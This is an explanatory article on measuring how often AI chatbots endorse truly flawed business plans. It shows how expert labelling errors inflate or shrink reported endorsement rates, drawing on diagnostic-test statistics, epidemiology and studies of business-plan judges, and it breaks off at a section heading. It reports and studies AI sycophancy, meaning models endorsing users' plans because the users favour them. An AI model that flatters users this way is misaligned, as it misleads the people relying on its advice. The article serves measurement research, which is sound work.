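# Correcting measured AI endorsement rates when experts mislabel plans as flawed or sound

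## What it means to measure endorsement of flawed plans

People ask AI chatbots whether to leave a job, lend money to a relative or open a second shop. The chatbot, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies), often answers that the plan is a good one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that such models endorse users' actions 47% more often than humans do, on average. That figure covers both sensible and foolish actions, so it can't show on its own whether the advice is bad. A more informative measure is the share of truly flawed plans that the AI endorses.

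Before anyone can compute that share, someone, usually an expert or a panel, has to decide which plans are flawed. Experts are sometimes wrong, and their mistakes can make the reported rate too high or too low. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem since at least the 1960s, because they have to judge new tests against imperfect older ones. The main corrections, including the Rogan–Gladen formula, come from their field.

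### The procedure and its notation

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 plans written by small-business owners. An expert or panel reads each plan and labels it "flawed" or "sound" without seeing any AI output. The researchers then present each plan to the AI as the business owner would, asking whether to go ahead. A coder reads each reply and records whether it supports going ahead. Finally, the researchers report the share of plans labeled "flawed" that the AI endorsed.

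Each plan has three yes-or-no variables. F is its true status (F = 1 for flawed, F = 0 for sound), L is the expert label (L = 1 for "flawed"), and E is endorsement (E = 1 if the reply supports the plan). The study records only L and E, so its results fit in a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented, and every example uses the same 1,000 plans.

| | AI endorses (E = 1) | AI does not endorse (E = 0) | Total |
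|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label "flawed" (L = 1) | 108 | 132 | 240 |
| Expert label "sound" (L = 0) | 622 | 138 | 760 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The top row gives the measured endorsement rate that a study would normally report, m1 = 108/240 = 45%. This rate is m1 = P(E = 1 | L = 1), the probability of endorsement given a "flawed" label. The goal is to estimate e1 = P(E = 1 | F = 1), the probability of endorsement given that the plan is actually flawed.

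Nobody running a real study observes F, but we can choose it in an invented example. If 200 of the plans are truly flawed and 800 are sound, the remaining quantities also have values.

| Symbol | Name | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | Share flawed | Truly flawed plans among all plans | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Se | Sensitivity of the experts | Truly flawed plans that experts label flawed | 160/200 = 80% |
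| Sp | Specificity of the experts | Truly sound plans that experts label sound | 720/800 = 90% |
| 1 − Sp | False-alarm rate | Truly sound plans that experts label flawed | 80/800 = 10% |
| – | Label precision | Plans with a "flawed" label that are truly flawed | 160/240 = 67% |
| e1 | True endorsement rate on flawed plans | Truly flawed plans that the AI endorses | 50/200 = 25% |
| e0 | True endorsement rate on sound plans | Truly sound plans that the AI endorses | 680/800 = 85% |

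So the study reports an endorsement rate of 45% for an AI whose true rate is 25%, even though nobody has miscounted and the experts are fairly accurate. They correctly identify four in five flawed plans and mislabel one in ten sound plans as flawed.

### Three meanings of "flawed"

All of this assumes that each plan is in fact either flawed or sound, so an expert's label can be right or wrong. Whether that is true, and which plans are flawed, depends on what "flawed" means.

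A baker wants to open a second shop. She plans to fit it out with a £40,000 loan, which she must repay in one sum after twelve months. Her own forecast shows £15,000 in the bank on that day, and the plan names no other source of money. Anyone who compares the forecast with the loan terms can see the shortfall. Her plan is flawed if "flawed" means having a disqualifying defect that is visible when she makes the decision (the defect meaning).

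She goes ahead anyway. A hotel signs a supply contract in the tenth month and pays in advance, she repays the loan, and both shops do well. If a flawed plan is one that later fails (the outcome meaning), her plan was sound.

Three retail advisers read the plan, and two voted against it because they thought the street had enough bakeries. None of them mentioned the loan. If a flawed plan is one that a panel dislikes (the panel meaning), her plan was flawed, but for a reason unrelated to the defect. If she replaced the loan with a five-year one that she could afford, the defect would be gone, but the two votes against the plan would stand. Even the repaired plan could fail if roadworks emptied the street next spring.

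Whether the advisers' "flawed" verdict on the original plan was accurate depends on what "flawed" means. Under the defect meaning, the verdict is a hit and counts towards Se. Under the outcome meaning, it is a false alarm and counts against Sp. Under the panel meaning, it can't be wrong, because the verdict is what makes the plan flawed. An expert's sensitivity and specificity are therefore undefined until someone chooses a meaning, and an Se figure from a study that used one meaning does not apply to a study that uses another.

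The panel meaning sets Se and Sp to 100% by definition, so m1 equals e1 and there is nothing left to correct. The result then describes how often the AI disagrees with these particular people, which may be a perfectly good thing to measure. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) estimates agreement between a fixed AI system and a future qualified reader, and states that this is not biological correctness. His data also show that a reader's verdict can change between readings. The same five readers marked the same tissue images with and without algorithmic suggestions, and in 19.62% of 5,188 pairings the reader switched from agreeing with the AI to disagreeing or the reverse. Average agreement was about 55% under both conditions.

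Results seem to depend even more on who sits on the panel when experts judge business ideas. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score about 300 product ideas on six dimensions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For ideas in language technology, alpha was −0.03 on technical validity and −0.23 on whether anyone needed the product, but 0.48 on market size. Experts agreed more on the coarser question of which ideas belonged in the top half. Each expert also seems to have been fairly consistent, since automatic judges predicted an expert's scores better when they had seen that expert's earlier scores than when they had seen other people's. The experts were applying different standards, and taking a majority vote doesn't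 produce a shared one.

Hirota and colleagues' procedure contains something close to the defect meaning. Experts scored an idea's other qualities only if it scored above 2 out of 4 for specificity, and they scored its novelty only if it also scored above the lowest mark for technical validity. Missing either threshold stopped the scoring, whatever the idea's other strengths. But the thresholds depend on experts' judgments, and experts barely agreed on specificity in language technology, where alpha was only 0.06. That figure is for the full four-point scale, and agreement on whether an idea passed or failed may have been better.

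The outcome meaning looks more objective, since a shop either closes or it doesn't, but using it is slow and means blaming advisers for things nobody could have foreseen. Finance has the same problem. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) covers judging investment rationales before any returns exist, and treats agreement with realised returns and agreement with expert committees as separate matters. The defect meaning fits advice best because it means judging the AI on the information it had when the owner asked, and F has that meaning from here on. The criteria for a disqualifying defect still need to be written down before the experts start.

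One way to know F without trusting an expert is to plant the flaw. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) inserted deliberately flawed assumptions into business scenarios and recorded whether models challenged them. Every scenario with a planted assumption has F = 1 by construction. But a planted flaw may be easier to spot than the ones that owners produce unaided, and a scenario without one may still be bad for reasons that its writer overlooked. Plans from real people still require someone to judge whether they are flawed.

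### The AI as a diagnostic test

Measuring how often an AI endorses flawed plans poses the same problem as evaluating a diagnostic test in medicine, with the plan as the patient and the flaw as the disease. Researchers compare the new test, called the index test, with a reference standard. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to test makers, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Even the best available method can err, and statisticians call one that does an imperfect reference standard.

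Here the AI is the index test and the expert is the imperfect reference. The AI returns a positive result, "flaw present", when it declines to endorse. An endorsement of a flawed plan is then a missed diagnosis, and e1 is the AI's false-negative rate. Its sensitivity as a detector of flaws is 1 − e1, or 75% in the example, and its specificity is e0, or 85%. (Se and Sp, in the notation above, always belong to the experts.)

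Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls rates measured against an imperfect reference "apparent", so m1 is an apparent false-negative rate. His main case is a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, which its makers had compared with a laboratory PCR test. The apparent false-negative rate was 8.3% in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. But PCR also misses infections, and Obradović calculates that if it catches 90% of them and never gives a false positive, the true rate in the final data was between 20% and 23.9%. Under those assumptions the apparent rate was too low, whereas in the bakery-plan example m1 is too high. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, note that ignoring the reference's errors can make a new test look better or worse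 than it is.

The gap can be very large. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed AI systems that detect infection at the roots of teeth. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against the consensus of people reading the same X-ray images, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that readers had assessed blind. They offer these figures as an illustration, and part of the difference might come from different patients. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) avoids this problem because the researchers rescored identical decisions. Extraverted annotators were significantly less accurate under the original labels, but this association disappeared under an independent radiologist's standard.

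When a study has no acceptable reference standard and can't construct one, FDA advises reporting "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", along with the full two-by-two table, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong". By that rule, the example's 45% is the rate at which the AI disagreed with some experts by endorsing plans they had called flawed.

The analogy is imperfect. Whether a patient has an infection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a biopsy or later scan can sometimes confirm it, but no comparable test exists for a business plan. FDA allows an expert panel to construct a reference standard from explicit criteria, preferably before any data are collected and independently of the new test's results. For plans, the nearest equivalent is a written list of disqualifying defects.

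### Wrong labels and misread replies

A person can also make a mistake when coding the AI's reply. Suppose the AI tells the baker, "Lovely idea! Just sort out that loan before you sign anything." One coder records an endorsement and another records a warning. They disagree about E, not about whether her plan is flawed. Misreading the reply puts the plan in the wrong column of the two-by-two table, rather than in the wrong row, where a wrong label would put it.

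Researchers write grading rules for such cases. Under the instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a polite opening does not count as agreement if a correction follows. "You are right" usually does count, even when the rest of the reply explains why the user is wrong, because the explicit agreement is misleading. Reasonable people could reverse the second rule, which would change m1.

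Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, annotate separately whether the user's claim is valid and where the reply falls on a seven-step range from strong challenge to explicit validation. Their automated grader matched the human majority on 275 of 299 prompt–reply pairs (about 92%), though the humans were three of the authors, who had first discussed the conflicting cases. Replies that open with a yes or no are easier to grade. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used a simple text-matching program for these and a list of stock phrases for the rest. In a check of 100 phrase-matched replies, the program agreed with human judgement 95–96% of the time. Free-form answers are harder to grade. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, report a kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1)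 of 0.70 between their grading model and the majority of four human annotators, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of annotators.

A coder who misreads one reply in twenty, at random and in both directions, changes the example's 45% to 45.5%. A coder who takes every warm opening for an endorsement distorts the figure more. Still, the replies are on file, and anyone who doubts the coding can reread them under a clearer rule. Rereading a plan does not reveal its true status in the same way, because it only produces another expert label. In some medical studies, errors in the new test and in the reference come from the same source, since doctors must interpret both, and *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a joint correction for that situation. An endorsement study can mostly avoid this problem by hiding the expert's label from whoever codes the replies. In what follows, E is correct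 and all the error is in L.

### Why a high rate is not yet sycophancy

Sycophancy here means endorsement that the AI gives because the user favours the plan, beyond what it would give on the plan's merits alone. A true endorsement rate of 25% on flawed plans doesn't establish any sycophancy, because other faults could produce the same rate. The AI may have failed to connect the loan with the forecast, in which case it would have approved the plan just as readily for someone who hated it. Or it may be lenient about business plans in general.

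Some researchers define sycophancy more loosely. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's wrong claim. That seems a fair shortcut for sums like 18 − 12, which the model can surely do, but not for a loan schedule in a business plan, where the model is quite likely to miss the error. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) also require that the user give a cue, that the reply align with it, and that the alignment compromise accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Even then, one reply seldom shows whether the cue caused the alignment.

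Comparing a model's answers to opposite claims can show whether it is agreeing with the user or expressing a stable preference. Buchan put both sides of each question to a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it had a stable preference for books. *SWAY* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a score. It divides how often a model takes a position when the user leans towards it by how often the model takes that position when the user leans away, then takes the logarithm of the result. With base-10 logarithms, a score of 1 means the model takes the position ten times as often when the user leans towards it, and 0 means the user's leaning made no difference.

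In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) would reserve the word "sycophancy" for studies that also measure how people perceive the replies, and suggest "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for the rest. Even under a looser definition, to find out how much of the 25% is sycophancy, researchers would have to give the same AI the same 200 flawed plans again, worded as if by someone who doesn't want them to go ahead.

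## How wrong labels move the measured rate when the errors are independent

In the example study, the measured rate is 45% instead of the true 25% only because the experts mislabelled some sound plans as "flawed". Of the plans given that label, 160 were flawed and 80 were sound. The AI endorsed 40 of the flawed plans (25%) and 68 of the sound ones (85%), so nearly two-thirds of its 108 endorsements went to sound plans.

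### The mixture formula

To get the same result for any set of numbers, start with how a plan comes to have a "flawed" label. Either it is flawed and the experts catch it, which happens to a share π × Se of all plans, or it is sound and they raise a false alarm, which happens to a share (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). Label precision, the share of "flawed" labels that are right, is therefore

precision = π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)).

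The measured rate is a weighted average of the true rates e1 and e0, and the weights are the shares of flawed and sound plans in the labelled group:

m1 = precision × e1 + (1 − precision) × e0.

In the example this gives 2/3 × 25% + 1/3 × 85% = 45%.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. The rate e1 covers all flawed plans, but the formula applies it only to those the experts caught. This is valid if the AI endorses caught and missed flawed plans equally often, and if it endorses sound plans equally often whether or not the experts mislabeled them as flawed. If the experts and the AI tend to miss the same flaws, the formula no longer holds.

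Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same relationship for medical tests. He started from a study that judged a brain scan for one form of dementia against clinical criteria, which catch only 83% of cases and correctly clear 95% of other patients. In his worked example, a reference with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% makes a test that misses 9% of diseased patients appear to miss 24%. Sherwin also assumes that the errors are independent, which he considers reasonable when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. This assumption is more plausible for a scan and a clinical interview than for a business adviser and a language model that learned from business advice.

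### The example in whole plans

The rest of the example uses less favorable values. Of the 1,000 plans, 400 are now flawed (π = 0.4). The experts label 75% of the flawed plans as flawed and 85% of the sound plans as sound. The AI endorses 30% of the flawed plans and 80% of the sound plans.

| | Truly flawed | Truly sound | Total | Endorsed by the AI | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "flawed" | 300 (90 endorsed) | 90 (72 endorsed) | 390 | 162 | 41.5% |
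| Label "sound" | 100 (30 endorsed) | 510 (408 endorsed) | 610 | 438 | 71.8% |
| All plans | 400 (120 endorsed) | 600 (480 endorsed) | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |

So m1 is 41.5% against a true 30%. Among plans with a "sound" label the AI endorses 71.8%, against a true 80%.

The bias in m1 has fallen from 20 points to 11.5, even though these experts are worse than the earlier ones on both counts. The main reason is that flawed plans are twice as common as before, so a larger share of the "flawed" labels are right (77%, up from 67%). This AI's endorsement rates for flawed and sound plans are also closer together, which reduces the bias further.

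Subtracting e1 from both sides of the mixture formula shows what determines the bias:

m1 − e1 = (1 − precision) × (e0 − e1).

Since precision can't exceed 1, the measured rate m1 is too high whenever the experts raise some false alarms and the AI endorses sound plans more often than flawed ones, as any useful adviser does. If the AI endorses both kinds equally often, m1 is accurate however poor the labels are. If it endorses flawed plans more often, false alarms make m1 too low.

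Wrong labels can make a good adviser look worse than an AI that endorses nothing. An AI that endorsed every sound plan and no flawed ones would still endorse the 90 sound plans among the 390 labelled "flawed", so the study would report a rate of 23%, compared with 0% for an AI that endorsed nothing.

Labelling errors can also reverse a comparison between two AIs. Suppose a new version improves on both rates, endorsing 28% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones. Among the 390 plans labelled "flawed", it endorses 84 that are flawed and 81 that are sound, or 165 in total. Its m1 is therefore 42.3%, slightly worse than the old version's 41.5%, because 90 of those plans are actually sound and the new version endorses more of them.

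### False alarms and rare flaws

If the experts never raise a false alarm (Sp = 1), every plan labelled "flawed" is flawed, and m1 equals e1 at any sensitivity above zero. Experts who catch 75% of the 400 flawed plans label 300 of them "flawed", and the AI endorses 90 of those. Experts who catch only 25% label 100, and the AI endorses 30. The rate is 30% in both cases because missed flaws make the labelled group smaller without changing its composition.

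Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid tests, comes close to this case. It practically never finds typhoid in someone who doesn't have it, but it misses about half of infections. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, constructed an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid and a new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Measured against blood culture, the new test's sensitivity is correctly estimated at 80%, but its specificity appears to be 82.2% because infections that it detects and the culture missed count as false positives. Their example also includes a hypothetical reference with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. This reference catches far more infections than blood culture, but by the mixture formula, the new test's sensitivity measured against it would appear to be only 51%.

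The errors in Obradović's COVID-19 example are not independent, so it is not a counterexample. He assumed that PCR never gives a false positive, and the antigen test's apparent miss rate was still too low, a result that independent errors can't produce. His upper figure of 23.9% follows if the antigen test misses every infection that PCR misses.

When there are some false alarms, the damage they do depends on how common flawed plans are. The odds that a "flawed" label is right are

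π/(1 − π) × Se/(1 − Sp),

which in the example is 2/3 × 5, or 300 to 90. Keep the same experts and the same AI, but suppose only 100 of the 1,000 plans are flawed. The experts catch 75 of them and wrongly label 135 of the 900 sound plans, so most "flawed" labels are now wrong. On average the AI endorses 22.5 of the 75 and 108 of the 135. That makes m1 130.5/210, or 62.1%, more than twice the true rate. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

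| Share truly flawed (π) | Plans labelled "flawed" | Label precision | Measured rate m1 (true rate 30%) | Rate among "sound" labels (true rate 80%) | Measured gap (true gap 50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 570 | 92% | 33.9% | 59.7% | 25.7 points |
| 40% | 390 | 77% | 41.5% | 71.8% | 30.3 points |
| 20% | 270 | 56% | 52.2% | 76.6% | 24.4 points |
| 10% | 210 | 36% | 62.1% | 78.4% | 16.3 points |
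| 5% | 180 | 21% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 9.7 points |

As flawed plans become rarer, m1 approaches e0. When almost no plans are flawed, the rate the study reports for flawed plans is close to the AI's rate on sound ones. The rate among plans labelled "sound" is instead least accurate when flaws are common. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern for medical tests. As a disease becomes more common, the error in a test's measured sensitivity shrinks and the error in its measured specificity grows.

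Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that a test's measured sensitivity depends on how common the condition is unless the reference is perfect. Researchers often treat sensitivity as a fixed property of the test. Foody simulated a classifier whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 80% and checked it against references of varying quality. If the reference is wrong about 10% of cases, the mixture formula gives this classifier an apparent sensitivity of 50% when one case in ten is positive and 68% when three in ten are. An m1 from a set of ordinary business plans is therefore not comparable with an m1 from a set deliberately stocked with bad ones, even if the same panel labelled both.

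A panel has some choice about which errors it makes. With 10% of plans flawed, experts who caught every flaw would only lower m1 from 62.1% to 58.7% if their false-alarm rate stayed at 15%. Suppose the panel instead had to name the defect before calling a plan flawed, and that this cut its sensitivity to 50% and its false-alarm rate to 5%. Of 1,000 plans, it would label 50 flawed ones and 45 sound ones as flawed, and the AI would endorse 15 and 36 of them. m1 would then be 51/95, or 53.7%, which is still far too high but closer to the true rate than 58.7%. The panel would also label fewer plans as flawed, making the measured rate less certain.

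### Why the gap shrinks while the rate rises

Many studies report the gap between the AI's endorsement rates on sound and flawed plans, which is a rough measure of how well the AI tells them apart. In the example with 400 flawed plans, the true gap is 50 percentage points and the measured gap is 30.3.

Epidemiologists call this effect "bias towards the null", where the null is no difference between groups. They often compare how many people fall ill in two groups, such as those exposed to a chemical and those not exposed, using exposure records that contain mistakes. If those mistakes are equally likely whether or not the person falls ill, they make the groups look more alike, on average. Epidemiologists call such mistakes "nondifferential". Here the expert label is the grouping and endorsement is the outcome, so the errors this example calls independent are nondifferential in their vocabulary.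 They use "independent" for errors in the grouping that are unrelated to errors in recording the outcome, as in *Results on Differential and Dependent Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2012).

Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, give an example in which 100 of 1,000 exposed people and 50 of 1,000 unexposed people fall ill. The risk ratio, the exposed group's risk divided by the unexposed group's, is 2. If a tenth of the sick and a tenth of the healthy in the exposed group are wrongly recorded as unexposed, the risk among people recorded as exposed is still 10%, but the risk among those recorded as unexposed rises from 5% to about 5.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.83.

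When experts make mistakes in both directions, both measured rates change. The AI endorses 600 of the 1,000 plans however the experts label them, and the labels only determine which group each endorsement is counted in. The AI endorses sound plans more often than flawed ones, so the 90 sound plans mislabelled "flawed" raise that group's rate, and the 100 flawed plans mislabelled "sound" lower the other group's rate. This mixing both raises m1 and shrinks the gap between the two rates.

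"Bias towards the null" describes a comparison, and a single rate such as m1 has no null to move towards. The phrase can therefore mislead someone who reads only m1 into thinking that a study with poor labels understates whatever problem it found. In the example, the wrong labels make the AI look worse on every measure, because it seems to endorse more flawed plans and fewer sound ones than it really does, and to be less discerning.

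The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by

precision + (share of "sound" labels that are right) − 1.

In the example this factor is 0.769 + 0.836 − 1, or about 0.605. It doesn't depend on the AI, so it shrinks the gaps of two AIs that advise on the same labelled plans by the same proportion. The improved version that looked slightly worse on m1 has a measured gap of 37.5 points, well above the old version's 30.3. The gap is the safer measure for comparing AIs on one set of plans, though it is still a poor guide to how often either of them endorses a flawed plan.

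Missed flaws can't bias m1 on their own, but they do affect the gap. With no false alarms and a sensitivity of 75%, the gap in the example is 43 points instead of 50, because 100 of the 700 plans labelled "sound" are flawed. Whether misses or false alarms do more harm again depends on how common the condition is. In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) simulated studies with a true risk ratio of 4. When half the people were exposed and 10% of unexposed people fell ill, the average estimate fell to 2.67 with sensitivity lowered to 80%, but only to 3.50 with specificity lowered to 80%. When a tenth of the people were exposed, lowering sensitivity gave an estimate of 3.75, and lowering specificity gave 2.07.

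Whitcomb and Naimi's own simulations, with a tenth of people exposed and a true ratio of 2, show an even larger difference between the effects of the two errors. The average estimate was 1.85 when records missed 60% of the exposed people, but 1.69 when they missed nobody and wrongly included 5% of the unexposed. Consistent with this, IARC's *Information bias*, guidance from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, recommends favouring specificity when exposure is rare and sensitivity when it is common.

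### Where the rule fails

The rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study, and a single study's estimate can fall above or below the true value. In one of Jurek and colleagues' simulations, the true risk ratio was 1.5, and sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. The average estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19% of the simulated studies gave an estimate above 1.5 and 9% gave one below 1. A researcher who finds a 30-point gap is therefore wrong to write that the true gap "must be" larger, a mistake that Jurek and colleagues trace back to at least 1958. Correcting for independent nondifferential misclassification also does not increase certainty that an association is in the right direction (Greenland and Gustafson, 2006).

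Collecting more plans reduces the scatter but not the bias, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods*. With 100,000 plans, the measured rate in the example study would still be about 41.5%, with a narrower confidence interval.

The labels also have to be better than guesswork, so Se + Sp must exceed 1. When Whitcomb and Naimi set both to 60%, the average estimate fell to 1.07. When they set both to 40%, it fell to 0.93, so the exposed group appeared slightly safer although its true risk was double. An expert panel seems unlikely to label plans that badly, but one that uses a different definition of "flawed" could.

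More realistically, the errors may be only roughly independent. According to Jurek and colleagues, small departures from exact nondifferentiality can produce substantial bias away from the null. Hiding the AI's replies from the experts helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of people who report their family history of a disease before anyone knows who will develop it. Those with a strong history may remember it better and are also more likely to fall ill, so the accuracy of the answers still depends on the outcome. Similarly, a fluent, confident plan may persuade both an expert and an AI, even if neither sees the other's verdict.

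Errors in the two variables can also be linked. The standard case in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026) is a questionnaire in which people report both their exposure and their illness.

The results so far assume two labels. With three or more, label errors can move some comparisons away from the null. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) showed in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* that estimates for middle categories can become too large or change direction, and that a trend across categories can reverse. Suppose experts sort plans into "sound", "minor flaws" and "fatal flaws", and the AI endorses 80% of plans with minor flaws, the same rate as for sound ones. If the "minor flaws" group holds 100 correctly labelled plans and 30 mislabelled plans with fatal flaws, and the AI endorses 9 of those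 30, its measured rate for the group is 89/130, or 68%, so it appears to mark plans down for minor flaws when it doesn't.

Merging the grades into two categories doesn't necessarily help. If experts score plans from 1 to 10 and a researcher calls everything below 5 flawed, most of the wrong labels will fall on plans near the cut-off. The flawed plans near the cut-off are also the ones an AI is most likely to endorse. So even if the scoring errors were random, the cut makes the labelling errors depend on endorsement. Van Smeden and colleagues and IARC both warn about this.

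The shrinkage depends on π, so it can differ between subgroups. If 40% of restaurant plans and 10% of software plans are flawed, the same AI and experts produce a measured gap of 30 points for restaurants and 16 for software. A researcher could easily conclude that the AI understands restaurants better, although the true gap is 50 points in both.

A comparison between whole sectors can even exaggerate the AI's discernment. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that errors in classifying people by exposure shrink the differences in average exposure between populations but leave each population's average outcome unchanged. The AI endorses 75% of software plans and 60% of restaurant plans, a drop of 15 points. The true share of flawed plans rises by 30 points between the two sectors, but the share that experts label "flawed" rises by only 18, from 21% to 39%. A researcher who drew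 a straight line through the two sectors would estimate that the AI endorses about 92% of sound plans and 9% of flawed ones, a gap of 83 points.

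## How well experts tell flawed plans from sound ones

In the example, experts catch 75% of flawed plans and clear 85% of sound ones, but those figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. Most researchers who have checked experts on business plans compared the experts' scores with how the firms later did. This method can give both error rates, but only under the outcome meaning of "flawed". Other researchers planted errors in documents and counted how many the experts found. This is closer to the defect meaning but measures only sensitivity.

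The sum Se + Sp roughly measures how good a set of labels is. It is 1 for guesswork, 2 for perfect labels and 1.60 for the example's experts.

### Judges' scores and what happened to the firms

The largest test comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition for people aged 40 or under. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compares the judges' scores with the state of 2,128 firms three years after entry. A Lagos business school's enterprise centre and the accounting firm PwC each chose ten judges, who knew local conditions and received training. The judges scored anonymised plans averaging 13,000 words on ten criteria, usually spending 30 to 45 minutes per plan.

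Among firms that won no grant, scores had no significant relation to survival, employment, sales or profits, and higher-scoring firms did, if anything, slightly worse. Among winners, higher scores went with more employees, but the relation was weak and was no longer significant once McKenzie and Sansone controlled for the larger grants that high scorers received.

If scores are unrelated to survival, experts will call the same share of later failures and later survivors "flawed", whatever cutoff they use. If they call the lowest-scoring fifth flawed, they catch about 20% of the failures and wrongly flag about 20% of the survivors, so Se + Sp is about 1. With labels like these, m1 is the AI's endorsement rate on all plans, which is 60% in the example.

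The judges did slightly better at identifying the most successful firms. The tenth of firms with the highest scores included 13–16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, where a random pick would include 10%. Under the unreasonably strict definition that every firm that ended up outside the top tenth was "flawed", sensitivity is 90–91% and specificity is 13–16%, and their sum is still only 1.03 to 1.07.

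McKenzie and Sansone found no stronger relation between score and outcome among low-scoring plans, which would have suggested that judges are better at spotting terrible plans than at ranking good ones. Some plans scored as low as 3 out of 100. But an initial screening had already removed about three-quarters of the applicants, so the judges may never have seen the plans that anyone would reject.

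The total score is also a poor measure of whether a plan has a disqualifying defect. It adds up marks on ten criteria, so the baker whose forecast can't cover her loan would lose marks for financial viability but could make them up with a good description of her market. Adding up the marks may also have hidden some of what the judges knew. Their marks for the owner's "ability to manage" predicted all four outcomes among the non-winners, even after a correction for testing many sub-scores. The same marks predicted none of the outcomes among the winners.

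A smaller competition in Ghana gave more encouraging results. Fafchamps and Woodruff (2016), in *Identifying Gazelles*, put 140 owners of small firms before panels of three or four judges, mostly consultants. The judges marked each written plan, heard a 15-minute presentation and asked questions for another 15 minutes. Over roughly the next two years, firms whose panel score was one standard deviation higher grew by 0.16 standard deviations more on a combined measure of employees, sales, profits and investment.

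Fafchamps and Woodruff don't report how many slow-growing firms the panels marked down, so we can't calculate Se and Sp exactly. We can estimate them roughly if we treat 0.16 as the correlation between score and growth, assume that both follow a bell curve, and split each at its median. The panels would then put 55% of the slow growers in their lower half and 55% of the fast growers in their upper half, so Se + Sp would be 1.10.

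These panels seem to have been most useful for telling the weakest firms from the rest. The scores still predicted growth when Fafchamps and Woodruff left out the highest-scoring quarter of firms, but not when they left out the lowest-scoring quarter. Someone labelling flawed plans would hope for roughly this pattern, though the sample is small and the Nigerian data don't show it. The Ghanaian judges also had more information. They met the owners, whose firms were nine years old on average, while the Nigerian judges read anonymous documents, most of which proposed new firms. Accuracy measured on panels that question the owner in person probably doesn't apply to experts who see only the text that the AI sees.

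In both studies, owners may have reacted to the judging, and prizes or training may have changed their prospects. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, mostly avoided these problems by using records from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Staff there wrote a short standardised summary of each new venture and sent it to an average of more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives, who said whether they wanted to work with the venture. The founders never learned how many had volunteered, and the service normally assigned two to four mentors regardless of the number of volunteers.

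Of the 652 ventures, 22.4% reached the market, meaning they went on to regular sales. A one-standard-deviation rise in the mentors' interest raised the chance of reaching the market by 3.8 percentage points. A rough conversion to sensitivity and specificity assumes that half the ventures sit one standard deviation above the average level of interest and half sit one below. Under that assumption, 26.2% of the higher-interest half and 18.6% of the lower-interest half reach the market. If "flawed" means "never reached the market" and the lower-interest half is labeled flawed, sensitivity is 52% and specificity is 58%, for a sum of 1.11.

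The average combines sectors with very different results. Mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but Scott and colleagues found no evidence that it did in consumer web services, enterprise software or consumer products. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts and reports the same difference. A bakery is presumably more like the second group.

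Much of the predictive power came from the interest of mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and Scott and colleagues suggest that this was because many varied opinions were pooled. A single mentor's response would make a very poor label. Mentors volunteered for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about, so even one who chose perfectly would have picked at most about 22% of those that succeeded.

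### Ranking well and drawing the line badly

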